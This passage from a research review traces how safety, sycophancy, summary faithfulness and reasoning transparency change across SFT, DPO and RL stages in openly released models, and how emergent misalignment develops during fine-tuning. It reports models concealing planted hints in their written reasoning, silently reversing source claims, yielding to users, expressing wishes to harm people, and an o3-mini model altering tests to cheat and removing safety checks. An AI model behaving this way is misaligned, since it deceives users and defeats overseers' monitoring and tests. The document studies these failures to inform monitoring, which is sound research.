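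Claims about remedies have the same problem. SafeLoRA adjusts the LoRA updates after training to preserve safety. For Qwen 4B trained on mathematics, its most accurate checkpoint was safer and more accurate than the best LoRA checkpoint. For Qwen 8B trained on science, it was less accurate, and its rate of harmful answers was 9.7 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for LoRA. Mahmoud and colleagues also found slightly more harmful answers on AdvBench with SafeLoRA than with ordinary LoRA.

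Vishnubhotla and colleagues' own experiments cover only small models and LoRA training. They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests. One of their sources, XSTest, pairs 200 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that resemble them, but they used only the harmful prompts. Where harmful answers became less common, the model may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may have started refusing more harmless ones too.

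## Stage-by-stage measurements in openly released models

Most of the experiments so far trained models specially for a study, usually on one or two goals. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from full pipelines that train for many goals. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released checkpoints from the end of the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, so outsiders can see at which stage each property changed.

OLMo 3 has two main branches, Instruct models that answer directly and Think models that reason in writing first. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, a pretrained (base) model from Meta. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, also has public checkpoints, although its preference stage uses a variant of DPO and its final version blends two checkpoints.

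The checkpoints show at which stage a property changed, but not why. Each stage changes both the data and the objective, so a change after DPO could come from the DPO loss, the answer pairs, or the combination of the two.

### Unsafe answers after SFT

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints on 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench. A Claude model judged whether each final answer gave substantive help.

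In the Instruct branch, the share of unsafe answers on AILuminate was 35.4 per cent for the base model, 4.8 per cent after SFT, 8.9 per cent after DPO and 9.8 per cent after RLVR. DPO and RLVR together undid about a sixth of the improvement from SFT.

The evidence from SORRY-Bench is weaker. The rate of harmful answers was 3.0 per cent after SFT, 5.3 per cent after DPO and 3.9 per cent in the final model, but a second run of the SFT checkpoint with the same settings also gave 3.9 per cent. On AILuminate, the second SFT run gave 5.4 per cent, still well below the final model's rate. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counted more answers as harmful, the rate rose from 14.2 per cent after SFT to 24.1 per cent in the final model.

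The Think branch gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct branch at every stage. On AILuminate, 13.8 per cent of its answers were unsafe after SFT, 18.2 per cent after DPO and 15.3 per cent at the end of training. The branches had different training data, but written reasoning may also contribute to the gap. When Latif and colleagues switched on reasoning in four Qwen3 models without changing their parameters, unsafe answers rose by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points. The smallest increase could be due to chance.

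These results conflict with the Allen Institute's own safety score for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which improved at every stage. Different tests may explain the conflict. Latif and colleagues gave the OLMo checkpoints only harmful requests, so they could not tell whether DPO also made the models less likely to refuse harmless ones.

The Allen Institute also released models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of requests. The rate was 10.3 per cent after training on instruction following, 35.1 per cent after mathematics and 55.7 per cent after general tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model more or less safe, depending on the tasks and rewards. Because these models had never learned to refuse through SFT, the figures do not measure how well refusal survives such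 training.

### Reasoning that conceals a hint

A Think model's written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it reveals what influenced the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this by planting a wrong answer as a hint in the text around a multiple-choice question. It measured how often the model switched to the planted answer and how often the reasoning behind those switches failed to mention the hint.

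One study tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model and its earlier checkpoints on 100 questions. Every checkpoint answered each question correctly in at least half of its attempts, with 20 samples per question.

The SFT checkpoint followed hints most often but was the most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the planted answer was different, and wrote that it was going with the planted one. After DPO, the model followed fewer hints but concealed a larger share of those it followed. It tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present that answer as its own conclusion. RLVR reduced hint-following further but left the rate of concealment about the same.

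A model can conceal a larger share of the hints it follows without concealing more hints overall. If it follows 40 per cent of hints and conceals a quarter of those, it secretly follows 10 per cent of all hints. If it later follows 20 per cent and conceals half, the total is still 10 per cent, but someone reading its reasoning would miss half of the followed hints instead of a quarter.

Letting the model reason before answering substantially reduced hint-following after every stage except DPO, where it made little difference. This fits the transcripts, in which the model used its reasoning to justify the hint rather than check it.

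These checkpoints received only simple hints, because some could not work out the complex ones. Dhoot and colleagues tested finished models from several developers and found that they followed a hint without mentioning it much less often when the hint required calculation. The stage-by-stage result may therefore not apply to influences that a model has to reason through.

### Summaries that silently contradict their source

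A model can also be unfaithful to a text it has been given. Suppose a document says a study found that seat belts increase deaths, but the model's summary says the study found that they reduce deaths. The summary is closer to the truth about seat belts, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what the document says.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate disclaimer. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the percentage for conflicting ones.

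| Model | Gap after SFT (points) | Gap after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |

RLVR changed little in the two Tülu models, which finished with gaps of 23.2 and 31.4 points.

DPO also made the unfaithfulness harder to notice. On safety-related topics, including health misinformation and social bias, the share of Tülu 3 70B summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent. The share that weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges", rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

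A developer may reasonably not want a model to repeat dangerous misinformation. But the test accepted disclaimers, so a model could be faithful and still warn the reader.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the preference data to reject faithful summaries of harmful claims. This seems to be at most part of the cause, because when they removed the safety data in a controlled training run, SFT still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5.

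### Giving up correct answers after DPO

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that DPO increased sycophancy in OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected without naming another answer, in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The rate was about the same after RLVR.

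Blank and colleagues then varied the preference data. In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The stronger model was 22.5 times as likely as the weaker one to give up a correct answer. When they trained the SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35 per cent. When they reversed the labels, so that the weaker model's answers were preferred, it was 0.6 per cent.

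The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If model *C* writes every preferred answer and model *R* every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

reward(*y*) = ln[*p*(*C* writes *y*) / *p*(*R* writes *y*)]

Training on this reward pushes the student towards anything that *C* does more often than *R*, including behaviour no one meant to teach. Across 15 models trained with different teacher pairs, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates.

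The answer pairs themselves looked harmless. Only 4 per cent of the full preference dataset was multi-turn conversations, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that a data-tracing method linked most strongly to sycophancy did not make the model less sycophantic.

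The objective also contributed to the increase. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, whereas six other methods that compare good and bad answers matched or exceeded it. These experiments separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, which is not possible with the released checkpoints alone.

### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

Three other papers find important sources of sycophancy outside preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that pretraining and SFT establish most of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind to pretraining and another to post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) follows 741 checkpoints and finds that most model lines already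 yielded to users before post-training.

The papers did not all measure the same behaviour.

| Study and test | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Objects to a correct answer without naming another | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Yang and colleagues, SycEval | Argues for a wrong answer, either before or after the model answers | Switching from a right answer to a wrong one |
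| Yang and colleagues, opinion test | States an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two positions | Choosing the user's position |
| Yang and colleagues, ELEPHANT | Asks for advice, describes a dispute or makes a questionable assumption | Validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting the premise |
| Yao and colleagues | Suggests an answer in the question, or objects after the model has answered | Moving towards the suggestion, or abandoning a correct answer |
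| Huang and Cai | Disagrees with a moral verdict that the researchers wrote for the model | Changing the verdict more often than after a neutral reply |

Yang and colleagues applied their three tests to OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But those four included all three OLMo 3 tests, so for this model the results agree with Blank and colleagues on the direction of the change, though not its size.

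Expressing each score as a share of a later one also makes changes in the later stages look small. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. Tülu 3 agreed 84.8 per cent of the time after SFT and 92.0 per cent after DPO, so its SFT score was 92 per cent of its DPO score. If both scores are measured from that 50 per cent baseline, the share is 83 per cent.

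The evidence for an effect of SFT is strongest on ELEPHANT. When users asked for advice, OLMo 3 emotionally validated them in 47.1 per cent of the base model's coherent answers and in 83.9 per cent of answers after SFT, compared with a human rate of 19.3 per cent. DPO had a mixed effect. In disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, emotional validation rose from 74.0 to 87.6 per cent, but acceptance of the user's account of the problem fell from 87.7 to 70.5 per cent.

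Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction associated with agreement in each model's activations and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but OLMo 3 saw about 17 times as many SFT examples, so they concluded that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy.

That argument has two weaknesses. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations had almost no effect on the sycophancy of its open-ended answers, so the direction may not capture the behaviour well in this model. Counting exposure also does not account for the fact that DPO learns from the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families by Yang and colleagues' own measure.

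### Confidence can look like resistance

Yao and colleagues point out that a model may change its answers less often simply because it is more confident. They define a model's lead as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to that of the user's suggestion.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. The right answer's lead, measured as the log of the ratio between them, is ln 3, or 1.10. If the user suggests the wrong answer and this multiplies its probability relative to the right one by five, the lead falls by ln 5, or 1.61, and the model switches to the wrong answer. A post-trained model that starts at 95 and 1 per cent has a lead of 4.55. The same suggestion reduces that to 2.94, so the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion influenced it just as much.

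Among 13 checkpoints from five model lines, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such contrasts and four datasets, base models and their finished versions favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answer. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally confident. When the user named another answer instead, post-trained models switched on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly.

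This distinction helps explain the disagreement. Blank and colleagues tested only objections raised after an answer. The opinion test is closer to testing suggestions made in the question. SycEval combines both kinds of pressure in one score, which could hide a change in either.

### Sycophancy before SFT

Huang and Cai's results appear to contradict the finding that base models mostly keep their answers when challenged. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then compared how often the model changed it after an opposing opinion and after a neutral reply. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference between the two rates rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of *mid-training*, a stage between the main pretraining run and SFT that uses a smaller, more selective dataset. The difference was 54 points in the finished base model.

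A model may defend a verdict less firmly if it did not choose it, and moral questions may leave more room for persuasion than factual ones. OLMo 3's mid-training data also contained instructions, so its base model had already seen material resembling SFT data. Sycophancy before SFT therefore does not mean that ordinary web text produced it. In SmolLM3, mid-training likewise raised agreement on the opinion test from 71.4 to 96.1 per cent.

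Post-training then made OLMo 3's Instruct branch less likely to give up its verdict and the Think branch more likely to, with changes of roughly 15 points or less.

Averages also don't show whether the questions that make a model yield have changed. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make finished models yield, using earlier checkpoints. After accounting for Tülu 3 8B's answers without pressure, using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while using a different model trained from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Even if overall sycophancy begins before post-training, the later stages largely determine which questions elicit it.

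### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The answer depends on the behaviour and the training recipe. In these models, most of the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion or validate the user emotionally was present before preference training. OLMo 3 7B Instruct became more likely to give up correct answers mainly at the DPO stage, and the experiments with reversed labels show that the answer pairs helped cause this change.

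Preference training does not always have that effect. Yang et al., Blank et al. and Yao et al. all found that the released Tülu 3 8B model gave up correct answers less often after DPO than after SFT. When Blank et al. retrained the model on preference pairs from one strong and one weak model, as in much of the OLMo 3 data, its sycophancy more than doubled from the SFT level. The way developers built the pairs therefore explains the effect better than the use of DPO alone.

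The OLMo 3 result also doesn't show that people prefer flattery, because language models wrote most of the answer pairs and the labels came from either a fixed rule favouring the stronger model or GPT-4.1's judgment. The GPT-4o incident, by contrast, involved users' own ratings. Preference training of earlier models could still have indirectly influenced OLMo 3, even at the SFT stage, because those models wrote much of the SFT data.

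### OLMo 3 stage by stage

The table collects the OLMo 3 measurements. Higher numbers are worse in every row. All figures are percentages except the faithfulness gap, which is in percentage points.

| Property | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, AILuminate | 7B Instruct | 35.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 | Latif and colleagues |
| Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | 7B Instruct | 39.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 | Latif and colleagues |
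| Unsafe answers, AILuminate | 7B Think | 35.4 | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 | Latif and colleagues |
| Correct answers given up after an objection | 7B Instruct | – | 12 | 32 | About the same | Blank and colleagues |
| Correct answers given up, SycEval | 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| Agreement with the user's opinion | 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | Yang and colleagues |
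| Social sycophancy, ELEPHANT | 7B Instruct | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Faithfulness gap in summaries | 7B | – | 5.0 | 11.3 | – | Zahraei and colleagues |
| Concealment of followed hints | 32B Think | Uncertain | Lowest | Higher | About the same | Dhoot and colleagues |

The SFT, DPO and final cells within a row are the most comparable, because each study kept its test and judge the same. SycEval is a partial exception because it counts only questions that a checkpoint first answered correctly, so the set of questions changes as the model improves. The rise in its overall rate after SFT came entirely from mathematics, where the rate rose from 46.9 to 60.6 per cent, while the rate on medical questions fell from 86.7 to 81.6 per cent.

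Base models are harder to compare with later checkpoints because they need a different prompt format and often produce incoherent text. On ELEPHANT, Yang and colleagues discarded more than half of the OLMo 3 base model's answers for this reason.

Numbers in different rows can't be compared by size, so a 20-point rise in abandoned answers is not five times as serious as a 4-point rise in unsafe answers. The two AILuminate rows use the same test, but the Instruct and Think branches differ in both data and objectives.

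Every row gets worse between SFT and DPO, though the change on SORRY-Bench is small enough to be due to chance. The nine rows are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because most of them describe the same 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, trained on one set of preference pairs. RLVR also did some harm, as agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in that stage, more than in SFT and DPO combined.

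## Which property moves first when several are tracked in one run

Released checkpoints show what changed between training stages, but a stage can last thousands of steps. To find out which property erodes first, researchers have to test several properties repeatedly during one run. Most who have done this were studying *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm or dominate people when answering unrelated questions.

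This evidence is limited mainly because most of the training examples were deliberately bad. A developer who trains for mathematics and helpfulness doesn't intend to include such examples, so properties may erode in a different order in ordinary training.

### Insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code and counted a property as eroded only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse. This comparison excludes any damage that fine-tuning on secure code would also cause.

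Their alignment benchmark has 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power-seeking and human welfare. The tested model completes each sentence, and a Claude model scores the result from 0 to 10. The table shows the GPT-4o results as percentages, where higher is better.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
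| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Ethical behaviour (Machiavelli benchmark) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Alignment benchmark | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The deception score fell furthest, and refusal barely moved. Where truthfulness ranks depends on the baseline. The insecure copy scored 19.5 points lower on TruthfulQA than the secure copy, the second-largest drop. It scored 12 points lower than the original model, a smaller drop than on the alignment or ethics tests. The two figures differ because training on secure code had raised the TruthfulQA score. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so these results show how much each score fell but not when.

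The open-model runs show when each property fell. Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly all of these models twice, with different random seeds. Truthfulness fell in 13 runs and alignment in 7, but both fell in only 5. For each of those 5 runs, the table gives the last checkpoint before the insecure copy became significantly worse. Training lasted about 40 steps.

| Model | Alignment intact until step | Truthfulness intact until step |
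|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 36 |

Truthfulness eroded in more runs, but where both properties eroded, alignment usually eroded first. Two of the gaps are only four steps, about one checkpoint, so they are weak evidence of order. The method can also date a loss too late because it uses the latest checkpoint without a significant difference, so a score that is high by chance near the end of a run can hide an earlier fall.

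### Does stopping early help?

The training was meant to teach the model to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that lost alignment, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept at least 90 per cent of that skill, and the average over all seven was 93 per cent. Stopping early also protected truthfulness in 11 of 13 runs, keeping 99 per cent of the skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell when the model had learned at most 6 per cent of the task.

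For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

A model that seems safe at an early checkpoint may still have changed. Under system prompts that told it to be malicious or evil, or referred to insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained copy and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure copy. Under the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, at 45 per cent, was closer to the secure copy (36 per cent) than to the fully trained one (74 per cent).

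*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) is less encouraging about changing the training schedule. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data, and found none that improved broad alignment while keeping training loss as low or lower. The two results are compatible if skill levels off before loss does, since a checkpoint could then have 93 per cent of the final skill before its loss had finished falling.

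### Two medical experiments with opposite orders

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. Alignment fell in all of them and truthfulness in seven. Eleven models had their last safe alignment checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had none. Truthfulness often lasted much longer, staying intact until at least step 20 in four of the seven models that lost it.

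Early stopping could not preserve alignment here without losing more than 10 per cent of the training progress. However, the researchers measured progress by loss in the medical runs and by coding skill in the others, which may explain part of the difference.

In a workshop study, *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) found what looks like the opposite order. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 9,986 medical examples and tested it every two steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination, meaning fabricated or ungrounded claims, and for "evil", meaning an active attempt to harm or manipulate. Hallucination rose from step 2 and peaked at about 95. Malicious answers appeared at steps 14 to 16, and the evil score peaked at about 40.

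The size of this lead is uncertain. *Emergent Misalignment* reports a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets it reports are only 12 to 14 steps apart. With bad mathematics data, hallucination scores passed 60 while malicious behaviour stayed close to zero.

Model size cannot be the whole explanation for the disagreement, although Schreiber and Goldstein did find more severe misalignment in larger models. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is almost the same size as the Qwen model, yet its alignment was last intact at step 2 and its truthfulness at step 32.

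The choice of measures probably matters more. A model that learns to give false medical advice will almost by definition make ungrounded claims, so its hallucination score may partly measure how well it has learned the task. Most of the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA have little to do with the training data. The alignment benchmark can detect carelessness about human safety, whereas the "evil" score requires intent to harm. Hallucination and carelessness about safety are closely related to reckless medical advice, and both changed within the first few steps. Malice and belief in popular misconceptions are less related to it and mostly changed later, so on this reading the two studies largely agree.

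Checkpoint spacing could hide a short lag between properties but not a long one. Park and colleagues place steps 14 to 16 at 3 to 4 per cent of training. If their run went through the data once, each step used about 24 examples, and malicious answers followed hallucination by roughly 300 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 examples per step in their code experiments, so the same lag would fit within three of their steps. But spacing cannot explain why truthfulness in the Llama model lasted until step 32, after about 4,000 examples.

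The medical training also reduced the Qwen model's coherence by 25 per cent on the prompts that tested for malice and by 11 per cent on those that tested for hallucination, so some of the apparent hallucination may have been incoherence.

### Closeness to the training data, or weak suppression?

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closest in meaning to the training data erode first. The order should then change with the data.

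Park and colleagues instead suggest that the order depends on earlier training. Pretraining exposes a model to many false claims, and alignment training only lightly suppresses the tendency to repeat them. It suppresses malice much more heavily, so malice should take longer to return. If so, the order should be similar whatever data is used in later training, and malice should appear sooner in base models, which have had no alignment training to suppress it.

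Several results fit the first explanation. Insecure code contains flaws hidden from the user, and GPT-4o's deception score fell furthest after training on it. Medical advice concerns human welfare, which the alignment benchmark covers directly. Alignment fell in every model trained on bad medical advice, but in under a third of the runs on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI varied the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data. As the share rose, the model began to write vulnerable code before it misbehaved more broadly. Models trained on bad code were also more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

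*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false answers and measured eight traits from their internal activations. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism changed most, and they changed more when the answers were more wrong. All three were detectable in the training data before training began. These measurements show which traits changed most, not which changed first.

The closeness explanation is too easy to fit to results after they are known. Schreiber and Goldstein expected truthfulness to be closer to insecure code than general alignment is. Truthfulness did fall in more runs than alignment, but in runs where both fell, it usually did not fall before alignment. Measuring traits in the data beforehand, as *Knowingly Wrong* does, could make closeness a prediction that an experiment can refute.

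The evidence on suppression is mixed. In a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, a co-author of the original 2025 paper, reported that base models develop emergent misalignment too, and that they were more misaligned than instruction-tuned models when his group tested both in the same way. This fits the idea that alignment training suppresses bad behaviour, but it also shows that emergent misalignment can occur in models that have no alignment training to undo.

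The timing fits suppression less well. On insecure code, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 kept its alignment until step 36 in one run and showed no significant loss in the other, while the chat version kept it until step 8 in both. On medical data, the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B lost alignment sooner than their post-trained versions, but the base version of Llama-3.1-8B lost it later. Base models may have less alignment to lose, which would make a loss harder to detect.

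Refusal also fits the suppression account poorly. Developers train it heavily, and it barely changed in GPT-4o. But Qi and colleagues found that a single pass of training on harmless instructions weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so heavy training does not reliably make a behaviour slow to erode.

Closeness to the data therefore explains more of the results, though nobody has yet run the decisive experiment. That would mean training one model on several datasets for which the two explanations predict different orders, and using the same tests throughout.

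OpenAI found that any fine-tuning of GPT-4o, on good or bad data, increased hallucination, so it had to subtract the score of the model trained on secure code to isolate the effect of bad code. Truthfulness may therefore be easy to disturb in ordinary training, even when the data contains nothing false.

### Separate losses or one shared change?

Properties can seem to erode in order even if only one thing is changing. Suppose training steadily moves a model from 0 to 10 on a single scale of bad behaviour. If a hallucination test starts detecting the change at 2 and a malice test at 6, hallucination will seem to come first.

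Some evidence supports a shared change of this kind. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven traits in the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. A single combination of the traits explained 78.6 per cent of the variation across 48 training runs. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The pattern remained after the researchers corrected for overlap between the traits' directions, which alone would produce some shared movement.

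In the Llama and Gemma models, ordinary training on grade-school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The direction of internal change therefore does not always distinguish harmless training from harmful training.

The shared change only partly explains how often a model gives misaligned answers. Two Llama runs showed about the same amount of this change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent. The remaining differences among the seven traits helped distinguish the two runs.

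Some behaviours also change without the others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning because the grader did not detect when it altered the tests. By the end it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. Its score on the main test for emergent misalignment was still zero, but it had become more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of a goal. It did not hallucinate more about events after its training cutoff, although a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating did.

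This experiment is closer to ordinary training than most because o3-mini was trained with the kind of faulty reward a developer might use by accident, rather than with deliberately bad examples.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 steps of training on secure code removed almost all of GPT-4o's misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned whether models generally recover this quickly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

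At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. They did not test GPT-4o, so length may not explain its recovery.

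They also looked for a sudden change of direction in the trained parameters, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one at about step 200 in the first round, but behaviour did not change at the same time, and they saw no clear equivalent in later rounds.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but argue that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. Their result is also a reason for caution in studies of which property fails first, because if answer length can change how quickly a model recovers, it may also change the training step at which a property seems to fail.

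### A trained value under ordinary data

Training on ordinary data can erode a value that a developer has deliberately trained into a model. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. They trained copies on either general helpfulness or coding, and tested them on 30 English questions from ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals.

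| Training after the compassion data | Compassion score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7 |
| SFT on coding | 65.2 |
| GRPO on helpfulness | 15.4 |
| GRPO on coding | 30.3 |

Helpfulness training lowered the compassion score more than coding training did, with both SFT and GRPO. Seawell and colleagues suggest that giving advice and making judgements use largely the same internal representations as compassion, while coding uses others. The SFT results fit this version of the closeness explanation well. The GRPO results fit it less well, because GRPO on code still halved the score. Neither GRPO reward was meant to preserve compassion, and the two runs used different reward models, so the data may not be the only reason for the gap.

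Some of the loss probably came from a general decline in quality. On ANIMA's control questions, the score fell from 56 to 22 per cent after SFT on helpfulness but rose to 78 per cent after SFT on coding. About a tenth of the inspected answers from the helpfulness-trained model contained garbled or incoherent text.

The effect on broader moral reasoning is doubtful. On 67 English questions, the coding model outscored the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. When the researchers tested the same number of English questions as part of a multilingual set, the coding model's lead was only 2.8 points and could have been due to chance.

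General instruction data sometimes raises the compassion score instead of lowering it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a plain Llama base model scored 10.2 per cent on ANIMA. Training it on 5,000 examples from one of two general instruction datasets raised the score to 17.2 or 20.4 per cent, depending on the dataset. The datasets may have taught the model to answer questions better, or they may have contained some compassionate content. Whether ordinary training appears to erode compassion therefore depends partly on how compassionate the model was before it.

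### Five properties under one set of preferences

In an earlier study, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tracked several properties through ordinary preference training. They trained four pretrained models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, using SFT on the preferred answers followed by either PPO or DPO. The table shows relative changes, averaged over the models and both algorithms.

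| Property | Net change | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral acts | 31% better | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Toxic language | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | SFT |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower | SFT |
| Revealing private information | 12% higher | PPO and DPO |

Truthfulness and resistance to stereotypes weakened before privacy did. Most of this decline happened before PPO or DPO began, so optimizing a preference reward cannot have caused it. However, the SFT answers came from the same preference data.

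The properties may be less independent than they appear in the table. In the stereotype test, models had to say whether they agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was the bad answer. In the ethics test, they had to say whether an act was against human morality, and since every act described was immoral, "yes" was always the good answer. A model that became readier to say yes would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a cause of the rise in bias, and a greater readiness to comply as a cause of the privacy leaks. Adding acceptable acts to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at recognizing immoral ones.

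The fall in truthfulness needs another explanation, because in that test the models chose among four or five answers. The four models had no alignment training beforehand, so the truthfulness and resistance to stereotypes they lost came from pretraining. These may erode differently from properties that a developer has trained on purpose.

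## What monitoring would catch the erosion

A developer who watches only general ability can miss a large change in behaviour. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on answers written in a malicious character. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts, yet their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores but produced almost no malice, so a rule that stops training when MMLU falls would have stopped that run and missed the malicious one.

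Developers therefore need to test each property directly. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a panel of tests that covers every property worth keeping, including those that no reward measures. Fix the prompts, the settings and the judge.
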